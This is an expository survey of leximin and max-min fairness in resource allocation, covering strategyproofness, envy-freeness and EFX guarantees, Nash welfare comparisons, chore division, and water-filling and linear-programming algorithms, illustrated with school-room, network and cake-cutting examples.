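The reverse doesn't hold. In the counterexamples from the opening section, $(1,3)$ with $(3,1)$ and $(3,1)$ with $(1,2)$, the person with 1 can complain that they could have more if only someone with 3 had less. Radunović and Le Boudec draw both sets as compact and connected, so being able to move between the options without a jump isn't enough. Both sets lack the straight line between the two options.

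If we can mix $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the complaint leads to an improvement. Nine parts of the first and one part of the second give $(2.8, 1.1)$, which leximin prefers to $(3,1)$ because the poorer person has gained and the richer one is still richer. We can continue in this direction until both have $\tfrac53$. The complaint no longer applies there, since any further gain for one person would come at the expense of someone who has no more.

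Radunović and Le Boudec's existence proof generalises this step. If a leximin optimum $x$ on a compact convex set were not max-min fair, some feasible $y$ would give one person more without taking from anyone who has the same or less in $x$. Mixing a small enough part of $y$ into $x$ would then give that person more, take nothing from anyone else at or below their level, and take so little from people above that they stay above. The mixture would rank above $x$ under leximin, so $x$ could not have been an optimum.

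The theorem also holds for some non-convex sets of utilities, provided that the quantities people receive form a compact convex set and each person's utility rises continuously with their own quantity. In the two-sender network from the opening section, suppose each sender's utility is the square of its data rate. The set of achievable utilities is no longer convex, but we can still take a weighted average of any two achievable pairs of data rates. Each sender's new rate lies between its two original rates, so its utility lies between its two original utilities. The max-min fair rates are still $(5,3)$, and the utilities are $(25,9)$. The theorem also covers weighted fairness, in which user $i$'s utility is $x_i/w_i$, so a user with weight 2 is as well off with 10 units as a user with weight 1 is with 5.

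### Four guarantees and the conditions behind them

Efficiency and uniqueness don't guarantee that a lottery is fair or hard to manipulate. Kurokawa and colleagues required theirs to satisfy Pareto efficiency, proportionality, envy-freeness and group strategyproofness. Proportionality gives each of the $n$ schools at least $1/n$ of the most it could get. Envy-freeness means that no school prefers another school's lottery to its own. Group strategyproofness means that no group of schools can misreport their needs and make every member strictly better off.

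Simple rules fail some of these tests. Suppose a building has four free rooms, and one school needs three rooms while another needs two. A rule that fills as many rooms as possible always serves the school that needs three. The other school gets nothing, envies the first, and could get the rooms by claiming to need four. A rule that gives everything to one school drawn at random is proportional, envy-free and impossible to manipulate, but it can waste rooms that a second school could have used.

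The maximin rule can also produce envy. If three schools want one room and two other schools want another, the max-min value is 1/3, and the rule lets the two schools split their room 1/3 to 2/3. Leximin splits it evenly. We can't say whether the maximin rule rewards lying until we specify how it chooses among tied allocations.

Leximin has all four properties, and the proof relies on only four features of the school problem:

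- Convexity: for any two feasible allocations, another gives everybody the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.
- Equal maximum utility: the best outcome that each person could have is worth the same number to everyone.
- Shifting: we can hand one person's bundle to another person without affecting anyone else.
- Optimal utilisation: if nothing goes to waste, nobody with any other possible preferences would value a person's bundle more than that person does.

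Optimal utilisation is the most demanding condition. It holds for the schools because a school gets either exactly what it needs, which is worth 1, or nothing, which is worth 0 to anyone. Each guarantee relies on different conditions from the list.

| Guarantee | Conditions it uses |
|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | None, once an optimum exists |
| Proportionality | Convexity, equal maximum utility |
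| Envy-freeness | Convexity, shifting, optimal utilisation |
| Group strategyproofness | Convexity, optimal utilisation |

Leximin guarantees proportionality when all schools have the same maximum utility, scaled here to 1. A lottery that offers each school the whole stock of rooms with probability $1/n$ gives every school an expected utility of $1/n$, and leximin's smallest utility can't be lower because it is the highest available. This argument fails if the maximum utilities differ. For example, if two people divide one unit and one of them gets ten times as much utility from any share, leximin on raw utilities gives that person only 1/11 of the unit.

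The proof of envy-freeness uses the same kind of small change as before. Suppose Ash has a 30% chance and would have a 50% chance with Birch's lottery. By optimal utilisation, Birch's lottery is worth at least as much to Birch as to Ash, so Birch's chance is at least 50%. Suppose it is 60%. If we give Birch's rooms to Ash and nothing to Birch with probability 10%, Ash's chance rises to 32%, Birch's falls to 54%, and nobody else's changes. The new lottery is better under leximin, so the original was not optimal.

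Without optimal utilisation, a leximin allocation can leave envy even when the other three conditions hold. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) gives an example with five people who each value the whole cake at 1. Alice values the left slice at 2/5 and the middle slice at 3/5. Bob values the middle at 1/3 and the right at 2/3, and the other three want only the right slice. Leximin splits the right slice among those three, who get 1/3 each, gives Bob the middle slice, which is also worth 1/3 to him, and leaves Alice the left slice at 2/5. Alice envies Bob, since his slice is worth 3/5 to her, but she is already the best off of the five, so leximin gives her none of it.

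People can gain by lying when dividing a cake too. In the two-person cake from the opening section, leximin gives each person 3/5. If the one who likes every part equally reports that the right third is worth only a tenth of the cake, leximin equalises the reported values and gives that person all of the right third and 47% of the rest. Their true value for this share is about 0.65.

The four conditions hold in several other settings, including a computing cluster whose users need processors and memory in fixed proportions. Parkes and colleagues had shown that if these users benefit only from whole multiples of the bundle they need, no rule without lotteries can have all four properties. Lotteries restore convexity and therefore the guarantees. Without lotteries, people dividing indivisible goods have to accept weaker standards such as EF1, which allows envy that disappears when one item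 is removed.

### Why a group of liars cannot all gain

Truthfulness is the hardest property to prove. Kurokawa and colleagues start with a lemma about a school's "prefix" in a leximin optimum, meaning all the schools whose utility is no higher than its own. No feasible alternative can help one school in the prefix without hurting another school in it, however much the schools above the prefix would lose. If such an alternative existed, mixing a little of it into the optimum would improve on the optimum at the bottom of the list while the schools above stayed above.

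Now suppose that some schools lie and that all the liars gain.

1. Take everyone who gains from the lies, honest or not, and let $j$ be the gainer who had the least in the truthful outcome. Every liar had at least as much as $j$.
2. Since $j$ gains, the lemma implies that some school in $j$'s prefix loses. Among these losers, let $k$ be the one that ends up lowest. It can't be a liar, because the liars all gain.
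3. In the lying outcome, $k$'s prefix contains no liars. Each of them started at or above $j$'s level and rose, while $k$ started at or below that level and fell. Optimal utilisation matters here, because the rule sees the liars' false utilities, and these can't be lower than the true ones.
4. Go back to the truthful outcome. School $k$ gains, and no school in its prefix loses. A school that lost would have been a gainer from the lies that started below $j$, and $j$ was the lowest gainer.

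So compared with the lying outcome, the truthful outcome makes the schools at the bottom better off without hurting any of them, which contradicts the lemma. For all the liars to gain, an honest school that was no better off than any of them would have to lose, and leximin rules that out.

Suppose four rooms are available, and one school needs three while another needs two. Leximin gives each school a 50% chance of getting its rooms. If the school that needs two claims to need four, its chance is still 50%. If it claims to need one, it always gets a room, but it can't use a single room.

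The guarantee covers only groups in which every member gains. Some economists make the stronger demand that no group be able to lie so that at least one member gains and none loses. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that leximin meets this demand when every school needs one room and every building has one. It does not do so in general, and Kurokawa and colleagues give a counterexample with nine schools and three buildings that have four, two and one free rooms.

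Four schools compete for the big building. Three need all of it and the fourth, Oak, needs two rooms, so each gets in with probability 1/4. When Oak gets in, Elm takes the two rooms left over. Elm also competes for the middle building with two schools that accept nothing else, and each of these three gets a place with probability 5/12. Fir and Gum compete for the single room in the small building, and each gets it with probability 1/2, though Fir would also accept the big building.

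If Oak claims to need three rooms, only one room is left beside it, which is too little for Elm but enough for Fir. Elm and its two rivals fall to 1/3, Fir and Gum rise to 5/8, and Oak stays at 1/4. (The published version lists the middle building for Fir, but the figures work only with the big one.) Oak's claim helps Fir and Gum without hurting Oak, so all three would come out ahead if Fir and Gum could pay Oak for making it. A district that expects schools to make such side deals should not rely on the theorem.

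### When helping the worst-off costs nothing in total

In some problems leximin gives up nothing at all, and Lorenz dominance is the property that describes them. One vector Lorenz-dominates another if, for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, the sum of its $k$ smallest utilities is at least as large:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{(i)} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{(i)} \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n.$$

At $k=1$ this is the maximin comparison, and at $k=n$ it is the utilitarian one. A vector that dominates every other feasible vector is therefore best by both standards and is also the leximin optimum. When such a vector exists, the dispute about absolute priority has no practical consequence.

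Such a vector may not exist. Suppose one building has three free rooms, one school needs all three and three schools need one each. Leximin gives every school 1/2, so the three smallest utilities sum to 1.5. Always serving the three small schools gives utilities $(0,1,1,1)$, whose three smallest sum to 2, but this vector doesn't dominate either because its smallest entry is 0, below leximin's 1/2. Both lotteries always fill all three rooms, but leximin serves two schools on average instead of three.

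Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching*, found a broad class of problems where a dominating vector does exist. They match workers from several groups to jobs, and a group's utility is the number of its members who get jobs. The feasible vectors, including averages of different matchings, form a polymatroid. This means that any group's utility can be reduced, and that if one feasible vector has a smaller total than another, some group that has less under the first can gain without any other group losing.

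All Pareto efficient vectors therefore have the same total, and since leximin always picks an efficient vector, it picks one with the largest total. The example with a school that needs all three rooms fails the second requirement. The even split has a total of 2 and $(0,1,1,1)$ has a total of 3, yet no school can gain from the even split unless another loses. The two-sender network meets the requirement, which is why $(5,3)$ used the whole capacity of the common line. Longer networks often fail it. For example, a network where one data flow crosses three links, each shared with one short flow, has the same feasible set as the school example.

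Castera and colleagues also proved that on a polymatroid the leximin vector has the smallest variance of all the efficient vectors, which is not true of leximin in general. For any threshold $t$, this vector also maximises $\sum_i \min(t, x_i)$, so it minimises the groups' total shortfall below $t$. Someone who cares about poverty and not about rank would choose it too, wherever they drew the poverty line.

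Babaioff, Ezra and Feige showed in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) that a Lorenz-dominating allocation exists even for indivisible items if each additional item adds either 0 or 1 to a person's value, and no item adds more as their bundle grows. A school that needs three rooms at once violates this condition, because the first two rooms add nothing and the third adds value.

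### When there is more to share

A rule is resource-monotonic if nobody becomes worse off when there are more goods to divide. This seems a minimal requirement, since without it some people would have reason to oppose an increase in goods. Leximin meets it in some settings but not others, and when dividing a cake, the result depends on whether we scale the utilities.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that leximin on raw values is resource-monotonic, but it is not proportional. Suppose Alice and Bob each value only one slice, at 12, and Carl values that slice at 21 and another at 9. Leximin gives Alice and Bob 6 each and leaves Carl with the other slice, which is worth 9 of his 30, less than a third. If we first divide each person's values by what the whole cake is worth to them, leximin gives all three 5/12 of their own total. This version is always proportional, but it is not resource-monotonic.

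In one example, Alice and Bob want only the first part of a cake, which is worth 18 to each of them, and they get 9 each. Carl, David and Eve value that part at 8, and each also has a private slice worth 10. All five value the whole cake at 18, so the scaled utilities are 9/18 for Alice and Bob and 10/18 for the others. Then the cake grows by a slice worth 18 to each of Carl, David and Eve and nothing to Alice and Bob. If Carl, David and Eve split the new slice equally, each reaches 16, but the whole cake is now worth 36 to them, so their scaled utility falls to 16/36. They are now the worst off, so scaled leximin moves cake from Alice and Bob to them until all five are level at about 45%. Alice and Bob fall from 9 to about 8.1, although the cake has grown and nobody's tastes have changed.

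The guarantee for raw values requires that a bundle of goods be worth the sum of its parts. Classrooms don't meet this condition when a school needs two rooms and gets no value from one. If a building has one free room, a school that needs one room gets it with certainty, and a school that needs two gets nothing. If the district opens a second room, either school could use the building but not both, so leximin gives each a 50% chance. The new room halves the smaller school's chance, so that school has reason to oppose it.

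*The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) shows that leximin is the only bargaining rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and a restricted form of monotonicity in additional resources.

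## Checking the guarantees when items cannot be divided

Suppose two people share four identical items, each worth 1 to person 1 and 3 to person 2, and nobody may split an item or draw lots. Leximin gives person 1 three items and person 2 one, because the resulting utilities $(3,3)$ rank above the $(2,6)$ of an even split. Person 2 values person 1's bundle at 9 and would still value it at 6 with one item removed, compared with 3 for their own.

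This allocation fails EF1, or envy-freeness up to one item. If person $i$ has bundle $A_i$ and values bundles with the function $v_i$, EF1 requires that for every pair $i, j$ where $i$ envies $j$ there is some item $g$ in $A_j$ with

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}).$$

EFX is stricter because it requires the inequality to hold for every item $g$ in $A_j$, including the least valuable. Neither test requires full envy-freeness, which is impossible when two people want the only house.

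EF1 is easy to satisfy when valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. It always holds if people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. From your first turn onwards, each item you pick is at least as good for you as anything the others pick before your next turn. You can therefore envy someone only because of an item they picked before your first turn, and each person picked at most one such item.

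When items cannot be divided, a leximin allocation still exists and is Pareto efficient, because neither guarantee depended on dividing anything. It is no longer guaranteed to be unique, proportional or envy-free, because those guarantees relied on mixing two allocations, which requires dividing items.

Leximin does meet a similar test for utility levels if every item is worth something to everyone. At an optimum, no one could give up an item and still have more than the poorest person has now, because handing that item to the poorest person would improve the allocation under leximin. In the opening example the levels are exactly equal, and person 2's envy comes from comparing two bundles by person 2's own values. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) shows that the condition on items is needed, with an example that includes worthless items, where leximin fails the test although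 another efficient allocation passes.

### Scaling helps two people but not three

If we divide each person's values by their total, each of the four items is worth 1/4 to both people, and leximin gives each person two items.

Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, proved that leximin with this scaling is both EFX and Pareto efficient for two people with additive valuations, provided that every item is worth something to both. Suppose person 1 would still envy person 2 after we removed some item $g$ from person 2's bundle. Then person 1 has less than half of their own total. If person 2 also has less than half, they can swap bundles and both gain. Otherwise, we move $g$ to person 1's bundle and let person 2 choose between the two new bundles. Person 2 gets at least half. Person 1 gets either their old bundle plus $g$ or person 2's old bundle without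 $g$, and prefers both to their old bundle. Either way, the smallest utility rises, so the original allocation was not a leximin optimum.

Leximin can satisfy EFX when maximum Nash welfare, the rule that maximises the product of utilities, does not. Suppose three items are worth 5, 3 and 1 to one person and 5, 1 and 3 to the other. Maximum Nash welfare gives one person the item worth 5 and the item they value at 3, for utilities of 8 and 3. The other person would prefer the item worth 5 alone to their own bundle, so this allocation is not EFX. Leximin gives one person the item worth 5 and the other person the remaining two, for utilities of 5 and 4, which is EFX.

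The guarantee no longer holds with three people. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) give the following example in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*. This version adds names and multiplies all values by 30 to make them whole numbers.

| | Piano | Rug | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cleo | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Ann gets zero utility without the piano, so leximin gives it to her. If Ben gets the desk and the lamp and Cleo gets the rug, the utilities are $(30,10,6)$. If Ben and Cleo each get one of the desk and the lamp, and Cleo also gets the rug, the utilities are $(30,5,18)$. Leximin picks the first allocation because its lowest utility is 6, compared with 5 in the second. Cleo values Ben's bundle at 24, and at 12 with either item removed. That is still more than the 6 she gets from the rug, so the allocation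 fails EF1.

Each person's values add up to 30, but 20 of Ben's 30 points are for a piano he can't have. His values for the items that he and Cleo compete for are less than half of hers, which under leximin is a reason to give him more.

The scaled rule can also fail PROP1, which requires that each of $n$ people reach $1/n$ of their total value once we add one item to their bundle. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, give a seven-item example in which this happens for every rule with $a>0$ in the family that Arrow used to connect the sum of utilities with maximin. Leximin also fails PROP1 in this example. The first person values all seven items equally, the second puts almost all their value on the last item, and the third values only the last item. Leximin gives the last item to the third person and five of the others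 to the second, whose utility is still tiny. The first person gets one item, worth 1/7 of their total, and adding another would bring them to 2/7, which is less than the required 1/3.

### When everyone values bundles alike

Leximin's strongest guarantees are for people with identical valuations, such as heirs who care only about resale prices. Spliddit, a non-profit website that divides goods for its users, received a complaint about such a case in 2016. Three people had each valued each of five items at 200 points, and the site gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. Its algorithm guaranteed each person 200 points, the most that everyone could have at once, and then maximised the total, which was 1,000 points however the items were divided. This allocation also satisfies the maximin rule, but leximin gives two people two items each and the third person one.

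Plaut and Roughgarden proved that leximin is EFX for any number of people with identical valuations, additive or not, if adding an item to a bundle always makes it more valuable. Suppose somebody would still envy Jo after we removed item $g$ from Jo's bundle. Since everyone values bundles alike, the poorest person would too. Moving $g$ to the poorest person raises their utility and leaves Jo with more than the poorest person had before. Either the lowest utility rises or fewer people have it, so the original allocation was not leximin.

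The proof fails if adding an item to a bundle can leave its value unchanged. For example, if two people both value a camera at 1, a lens at 0, and the pair at 2, leximin gives both items to one person, because $(0,2)$ ranks above $(0,1)$. The other person still envies them after we remove the lens, because the camera alone is worth 1.

For such cases, Plaut and Roughgarden defined leximin++, which compares the lowest utilities first and, if they tie, the number of items the poorest person holds. It then compares the second-lowest utilities, then the size of that person's bundle, and so on. In the camera example it separates the two items, because the person with zero utility then holds one item instead of none. Moving $g$ to the poorest person now always counts as an improvement, since it raises either their utility or their number of items. Leximin++ is therefore EFX for all identical valuations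 in which extra items never lower utility.

Leximin++ achieves EFX here by choosing a wasteful allocation. Separating the camera and the lens gives utilities of 0 and 1, when one person could have had 2 without making the other worse off. In this example no allocation is both EFX and Pareto efficient, so leximin++ gives up Pareto efficiency and leximin gives up EFX.

Leximin++ can also produce an EFX allocation for two people with different valuations, even if those valuations are not additive. One person splits the items into two bundles by running leximin++ as if both people had that person's valuation, and the other person chooses a bundle. The resulting allocation may not be leximin for the two actual valuations.

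### Why Nash welfare passes

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximum Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient for any number of people with additive valuations. Assume that some allocation gives everyone positive utility, and suppose that under the Nash rule $i$ would envy $j$ whichever single item we removed from $j$'s bundle. Among the items in that bundle that $i$ values, let $g$ be the one with the lowest ratio of $j$'s value to $i$'s value. This ratio is no higher than the ratio for the whole bundle:

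$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)} \le \frac{v_j(A_j)}{v_i(A_j)}.$$

Because $i$ still envies $j$ without $g$, we also have $v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) < v_i(A_j)$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)}\,\bigl(v_i(A_i)+v_i(g)\bigr) < v_j(A_j),$$

which is exactly the condition for the product of utilities to rise when $g$ moves from $j$ to $i$. The allocation therefore did not maximise the product.

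If we multiply all of one person's values by ten, every product changes by the same factor, so the Nash rule picks the same allocation. In the opening example, it gives each person two items whatever units they use. With the values given there, the product is 12, compared with 9 for leximin's allocation. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) studied all rules that maximise a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ for some increasing function $f$. They proved that Nash welfare, where $f$ is the logarithm, is the only such rule that guarantees EF1, even if we consider only cases where all the items are identical. The same is true for scaled utilities with three or more people.

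Nash welfare also gives absolute priority to avoiding zeros, though, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. In an example from Celine and colleagues, 100 people share 100 items. The only allocation that gives everyone something leaves one person with a utility of 100 and everyone else with 1, and both leximin and Nash welfare choose it. Another allocation, which is also EF1, leaves one person with 0 and gives 98 others 99 or 100 each. If all values are whole numbers, the rule with $f(u) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1u$ also guarantees EF1, and it picks the second allocation.

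No rule is known to guarantee EFX for additive goods in general. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) reports that EFX allocations always exist for up to three people, but whether they exist for more is an open question. For values that are not additive, *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives an example with three people and eight items that has no EFX allocation. In that example, each item adds less value as a bundle grows. An allocation rule may therefore fail EFX because no EFX allocation exists, but this cannot explain a failure of EF1, since an EF1 allocation always exists.

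### Items with only two possible values

Leximin and Nash welfare choose the same allocations if every item is worth 0 or 1 to each person and valuations are additive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria*, credit this to Aziz and Rey and extend it to every measure that rewards narrowing the gap between two people.

Their proof uses chains of transfers. Ann passes an item to Ben, who passes a different one to Cleo. Ann ends up with one item fewer, Cleo with one more and Ben with the same number. If Ann started with at least two more items than Cleo, the chain improves the allocation under leximin and raises the product. Zhu and colleagues show that an allocation with no such chain is a leximin optimum. All leximin optima have the same sorted list of utilities, so they all have the same product.

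They are also EFX, as long as nobody holds an item that is worthless to them. If Cleo still envies Ann after we remove an item from Ann's bundle, Ann must have at least two more items than Cleo, and at least one that Cleo wants. Giving Cleo that item would have narrowed the gap.

The agreement ends when the lower value is positive. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) studies additive goods that are each worth either 1 or $k$ to a person, for a whole number $k$ above 1. It measures three guarantees. An allocation is $\alpha$-EFX if each person's bundle is worth at least $\alpha$ times as much to them as any other bundle with any one item removed. The other two guarantees use the maximin share, which is the most a person could secure by dividing the items into one bundle per person and receiving the worst. The pairwise version applies this to the combined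 items of every two people, and the groupwise version to those of every subgroup.

| Guarantee | Leximin, items worth 1 or $k$ | Nash welfare, items worth 1 or $k$ | Nash welfare, any additive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFX | $1/k$ | 1 | No positive fraction |
| Pairwise maximin share | $2/(k+1)$ | 1 | 0.618 |
| Groupwise maximin share | $1/k$ | 2/3 | $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$ |

All these fractions are tight, meaning that some examples come as close to them as we like. Leximin's worst case for EFX is a larger version of the opening example. There are $t(k+1)$ items, each worth 1 to person 1 and $k$ to person 2. Leximin equalises the utilities at $tk$ by giving person 1 $tk$ items and person 2 only $t$. Person 2's bundle, as a fraction of the other one with an item removed, is worth

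$$\frac{tk}{k(tk-1)} = \frac{t}{tk-1},$$

which approaches $1/k$ as $t$ grows. With $k=3$, it is 1/2 for four items and about 0.34 for forty. In the four-item case person 2's pairwise share is two items, worth 6, and they get 3, which already matches the bound $2/(k+1) = 1/2$.

Leximin guarantees at least a $1/k$ approximation of EFX because it limits the size of bundles. Let $m$ be the lowest utility. If someone had $m+2$ or more items, we could move one to the poorest person, and both would then have a utility of at least $m+1$. A leximin bundle therefore contains at most $m+1$ items. After we remove one, the remaining items are worth at most $km$ to anybody, and everybody has at least $m$.

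These worst cases depend on raw utilities. In them, people's utilities differ only in scale, so dividing each person's utilities by their total would give everyone an equal number of items. But the piano example shows that, with three or more people, scaling does not always protect against bad outcomes.

### How much of the maximin share leximin delivers

When everyone has the same valuation, leximin gives each person their full maximin share. That share is the highest value the least valuable bundle can have, and leximin maximises that value first.

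Leximin also gives two people with additive valuations their full maximin shares if we scale utilities so that both people have the same total. If person 1 splits the items into the two bundles that define their maximin share and person 2 chooses one, person 1 gets at least their share. Person 2 gets at least half the total, and person 1's share is at most half the total. Both utilities are therefore at least person 1's share, so leximin's smallest utility must be too. The same argument with the roles reversed covers person 2.

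For larger groups, scaling by totals guarantees no fixed fraction of the maximin share. We can extend the seven-item example to 31 items, again with one person who values all the items equally, one who cares almost only about the last item and one who cares only about it. If the second person's values for the first 30 items are small enough, that person gets 29 of those items. The first person gets one item, and their maximin share is ten.

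Dividing each person's utility by their own maximin share, leaving out anyone whose share is zero, solves this problem. Leximin then first maximises the smallest fraction of a share that anybody receives. In some cases, no allocation gives everyone a full share. But Lin and colleagues report that recent work has raised the fraction always achievable for additive goods to 7/9, so leximin on this scale gives everyone at least that fraction. However, computing the shares is itself a hard problem.

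Nash welfare guarantees only $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$ of the maximin share, which is 1/2 for three people and about 0.28 for ten. It did much better when Caragiannis and colleagues tested it on 1,281 real divisions from Spliddit, giving everyone their full share in more than 95% of them and at least three-quarters of it in the rest. Leximin on share-scaled utilities is still the better choice for anyone who needs a firm guarantee about maximin shares, although it doesn't guarantee EF1.

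### When the items are chores

For chores, utilities are negative, and leximin makes the heaviest burden as light as possible. If it uses raw burdens, the result again depends on how people use the scale. If person 1 rates each of eleven chores as a burden of 1 and person 2 rates each as 10, leximin gives ten chores to person 1 and one to person 2. People who report high burdens get fewer chores, just as people who report low values get more goods, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike the work.

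Switching to another formula can't solve this. Eckart and colleagues proved that, even for two people, no rule that minimises an increasing function of raw costs can guarantee EF1 or any fixed approximation to it. No such rule can therefore match the EF1 guarantee that maximising Nash welfare gives for goods.

Leximin has stronger guarantees for small groups when costs are scaled. For two people with additive costs, Eckart and colleagues showed that minimising the sum of their scaled costs, each raised to any power $p \ge 2$, gives an efficient allocation that is EF1, which for chores means that envy disappears when the envious person drops one chore. This covers leximin, because with finitely many allocations, minimising with a high enough power always gives the leximin one. Chen and Liu (2020), in *The Fairness of Leximin in Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved that scaled leximin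 satisfies the chore version of PROP1 for three or four people, meaning that each person's burden is at most $1/n$ of their total once they drop one chore.

The guarantee fails for five people. In Chen and Liu's counterexample, the burdens of the seven chores add up to 55 for each person. Three of the chores have a burden of 6 each for person 1 and 18.1 each for the other four people. Leximin gives all three to person 1, because a total burden of 18 is lighter than 18.1, and the others each do one small chore with a burden of 0.1. After dropping one chore, person 1 still has a burden of 12, which exceeds the fair share of 11. If the three chores each had a burden of 17.9 for the others, leximin would not give all three to person 1.

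When everyone has the same valuations, stronger guarantees are again possible, even for a mixture of goods and chores. Chen and Liu extended leximin++ to break ties in utility by the number of goods a person holds, then by how few chores they have. The resulting allocation satisfies a version of EFX in which any envy disappears if we remove any one good from the envied bundle, or add to it a copy of any one of the envious person's chores. When people have different additive costs for chores, an EFX allocation may not exist. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 counterexample by He and Tao with four people.

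## Computing the solution when shares can be divided

When shares can be divided, the feasible set is usually convex and so has exactly one leximin optimum, the max-min fair vector. The standard methods for computing it fix the lowest utilities first and work upwards. The fastest method needs the strongest assumptions about the feasible set.

### Water-filling

Water-filling raises everybody's utility from zero at the same pace. When somebody reaches a limit, we freeze them there and keep raising the others until nobody can rise any further. In the two-sender network from the opening section, the constraints are

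$$x_1 \le 7, \qquad x_2 \le 3, \qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 8.$$

Both senders' rates rise together to 3, where the second sender's line is full. The first sender's rate then keeps rising until the common line reaches its capacity of 8, which gives $(5,3)$.

A computer can jump from one freezing point to the next by dividing each line's capacity by the number of senders on it, which gives 7, 3 and 4. The smallest is 3, so the second sender freezes at 3. That leaves 5 units on the common line for the first sender, whose own line allows 7, so the first sender freezes at 5.

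Some networks promise each user a minimum rate. Water-filling then starts all users at their guaranteed rates and raises only the lowest rates. If two users are guaranteed 0.5 and 1, the first user's rate rises alone from 0.5 to 1, and then both rise together.

Bottlenecks give a quick way to check an allocation that somebody else has computed. In Bertsekas and Gallager's textbook, a link is a bottleneck for a flow if the link is full and no other flow on it has a higher rate. If every flow has a bottleneck, the allocation is max-min fair, because one flow's rate can be raised only by lowering the rate of another flow that has no more. At $(5,3)$, the first sender's bottleneck is the common line and the second's is its own line.

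Water-filling can give the wrong division when a sender has several routes. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, every link has capacity 1. The first sender has a direct link to its destination and a second route, whose last link it shares with the second sender's only route. If we raise the rates on all three routes together, the shared link fills when each sender has half of it. The direct route then continues to 1, so the totals are $(\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$. The max-min fair division is $(1,1)$, with the first sender leaving the shared link to the second. To find it, we have to apply water-filling to the senders' totals, with the constraints $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.

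### When equal levels are not feasible

Water-filling works only if the points it passes through are feasible. At each of these points, everyone whose utility is still rising has the same utility. The points are guaranteed to be feasible under free disposal, which means that we can lower any one person's utility, down to a fixed minimum, without changing anyone else's. Networks meet this condition because a sender can always send less.

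Water-filling can fail when people share a burden. Radunović and Le Boudec use the same three lines, but now the two senders are servers supplying one client, who needs at least 7 units in total. A lighter load is better for each server, so the fair division makes the heaviest load as light as possible. The second server can send at most 3, so the first must send at least 4, and the fair division is $(4,3)$. Water-filling looks for a point where the two loads are equal, which would require at least 3.5 from each server. The second server's line carries only 3, so no such point exists.

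Free disposal is sufficient for water-filling to work, but not necessary. If the lines carried 3, 3 and 4 units and the client needed only 3, free disposal would still fail, but equal loads of 1.5 would be feasible and water-filling would find them in one step.

### One linear program per level

In the load-sharing example, we can instead find the smallest number $T$ such that neither load is more than $T$. The answer is $T=4$, and only the loads $(4,3)$ achieve it. This works because the loads are allowed to differ.

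The general method uses linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear expression subject to linear constraints and for which fast solvers exist. At each stage some people are fixed at levels $t_i$ and the rest are free. We solve

$$\max \tau \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \ge \tau \text{ for free } i, \qquad u_i \ge t_i \text{ for fixed } i, \qquad u \in U.$$

The first program gives the max-min value. We then find the free people who are stuck, meaning that they cannot have more than $\tau$ unless another free person falls below $\tau$ or a fixed person falls below their own fixed level. We fix the stuck people at $\tau$ and repeat until nobody is free.

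The difficult part is finding out who is stuck, meaning at the minimum in every optimal solution. In the two-sender network, the first program gives $\tau=3$, and the solver may return any allocation from $(3,3)$ to $(5,3)$. If it returns $(3,3)$, both senders are at the minimum, but only the second is stuck, because the first could receive 5. Fixing both shares at 3 would waste two units.

Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2005), in *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem*, settle the question by solving a test program for each person at the minimum. The program maximises that person's utility while keeping the other free people at $\tau$ or above and the fixed people at their levels. The maximum is 5 for the first sender, which stays free, and 3 for the second, which we fix.

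If the feasible set is convex, at least one free person is stuck, meaning that no solution gives that person more than $\tau$ while keeping the others at their required levels. Otherwise, averaging the solutions that raise each free person would give every free person more than $\tau$, so $\tau$ would not have been the maximum. By the same averaging, all the people who are not stuck can rise together in the next round.

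Testing people one at a time can require solving about $n^2/2$ programs for $n$ people. We can avoid these tests by using the dual values that many solvers compute along with the solution. Each constraint $u_i \ge \tau$ has a dual value $\lambda_i$, and these values sum to 1. If $\lambda_i$ is positive, person $i$ has exactly $\tau$ in every optimal solution and is therefore stuck. In the network, the dual values are 0 for the first sender and 1 for the second.

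A person whose dual value is zero may also be stuck, though. Suppose that two people can each have at most 3, independently of each other. Both are stuck at 3, but the solver may return dual values of 1 and 0, so we would fix only the first person. The next program again gives 3, and this time the second person's dual value is 1. The procedure still reaches the right answer, but takes an extra round. Each program has at least one positive dual value, so we never need more than $n$ programs.

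We can find all the stuck people at once from a strictly complementary solution, in which each free person has either more than $\tau$ or a positive dual value. Every linear program with an optimum has such a solution. Interior-point solvers, which approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible set, converge to one. The simplex method stops at a corner of the set and may not reach such a solution. With the two independent limits of 3, a strictly complementary solution has two positive dual values, such as a half each, so we fix both people immediately.

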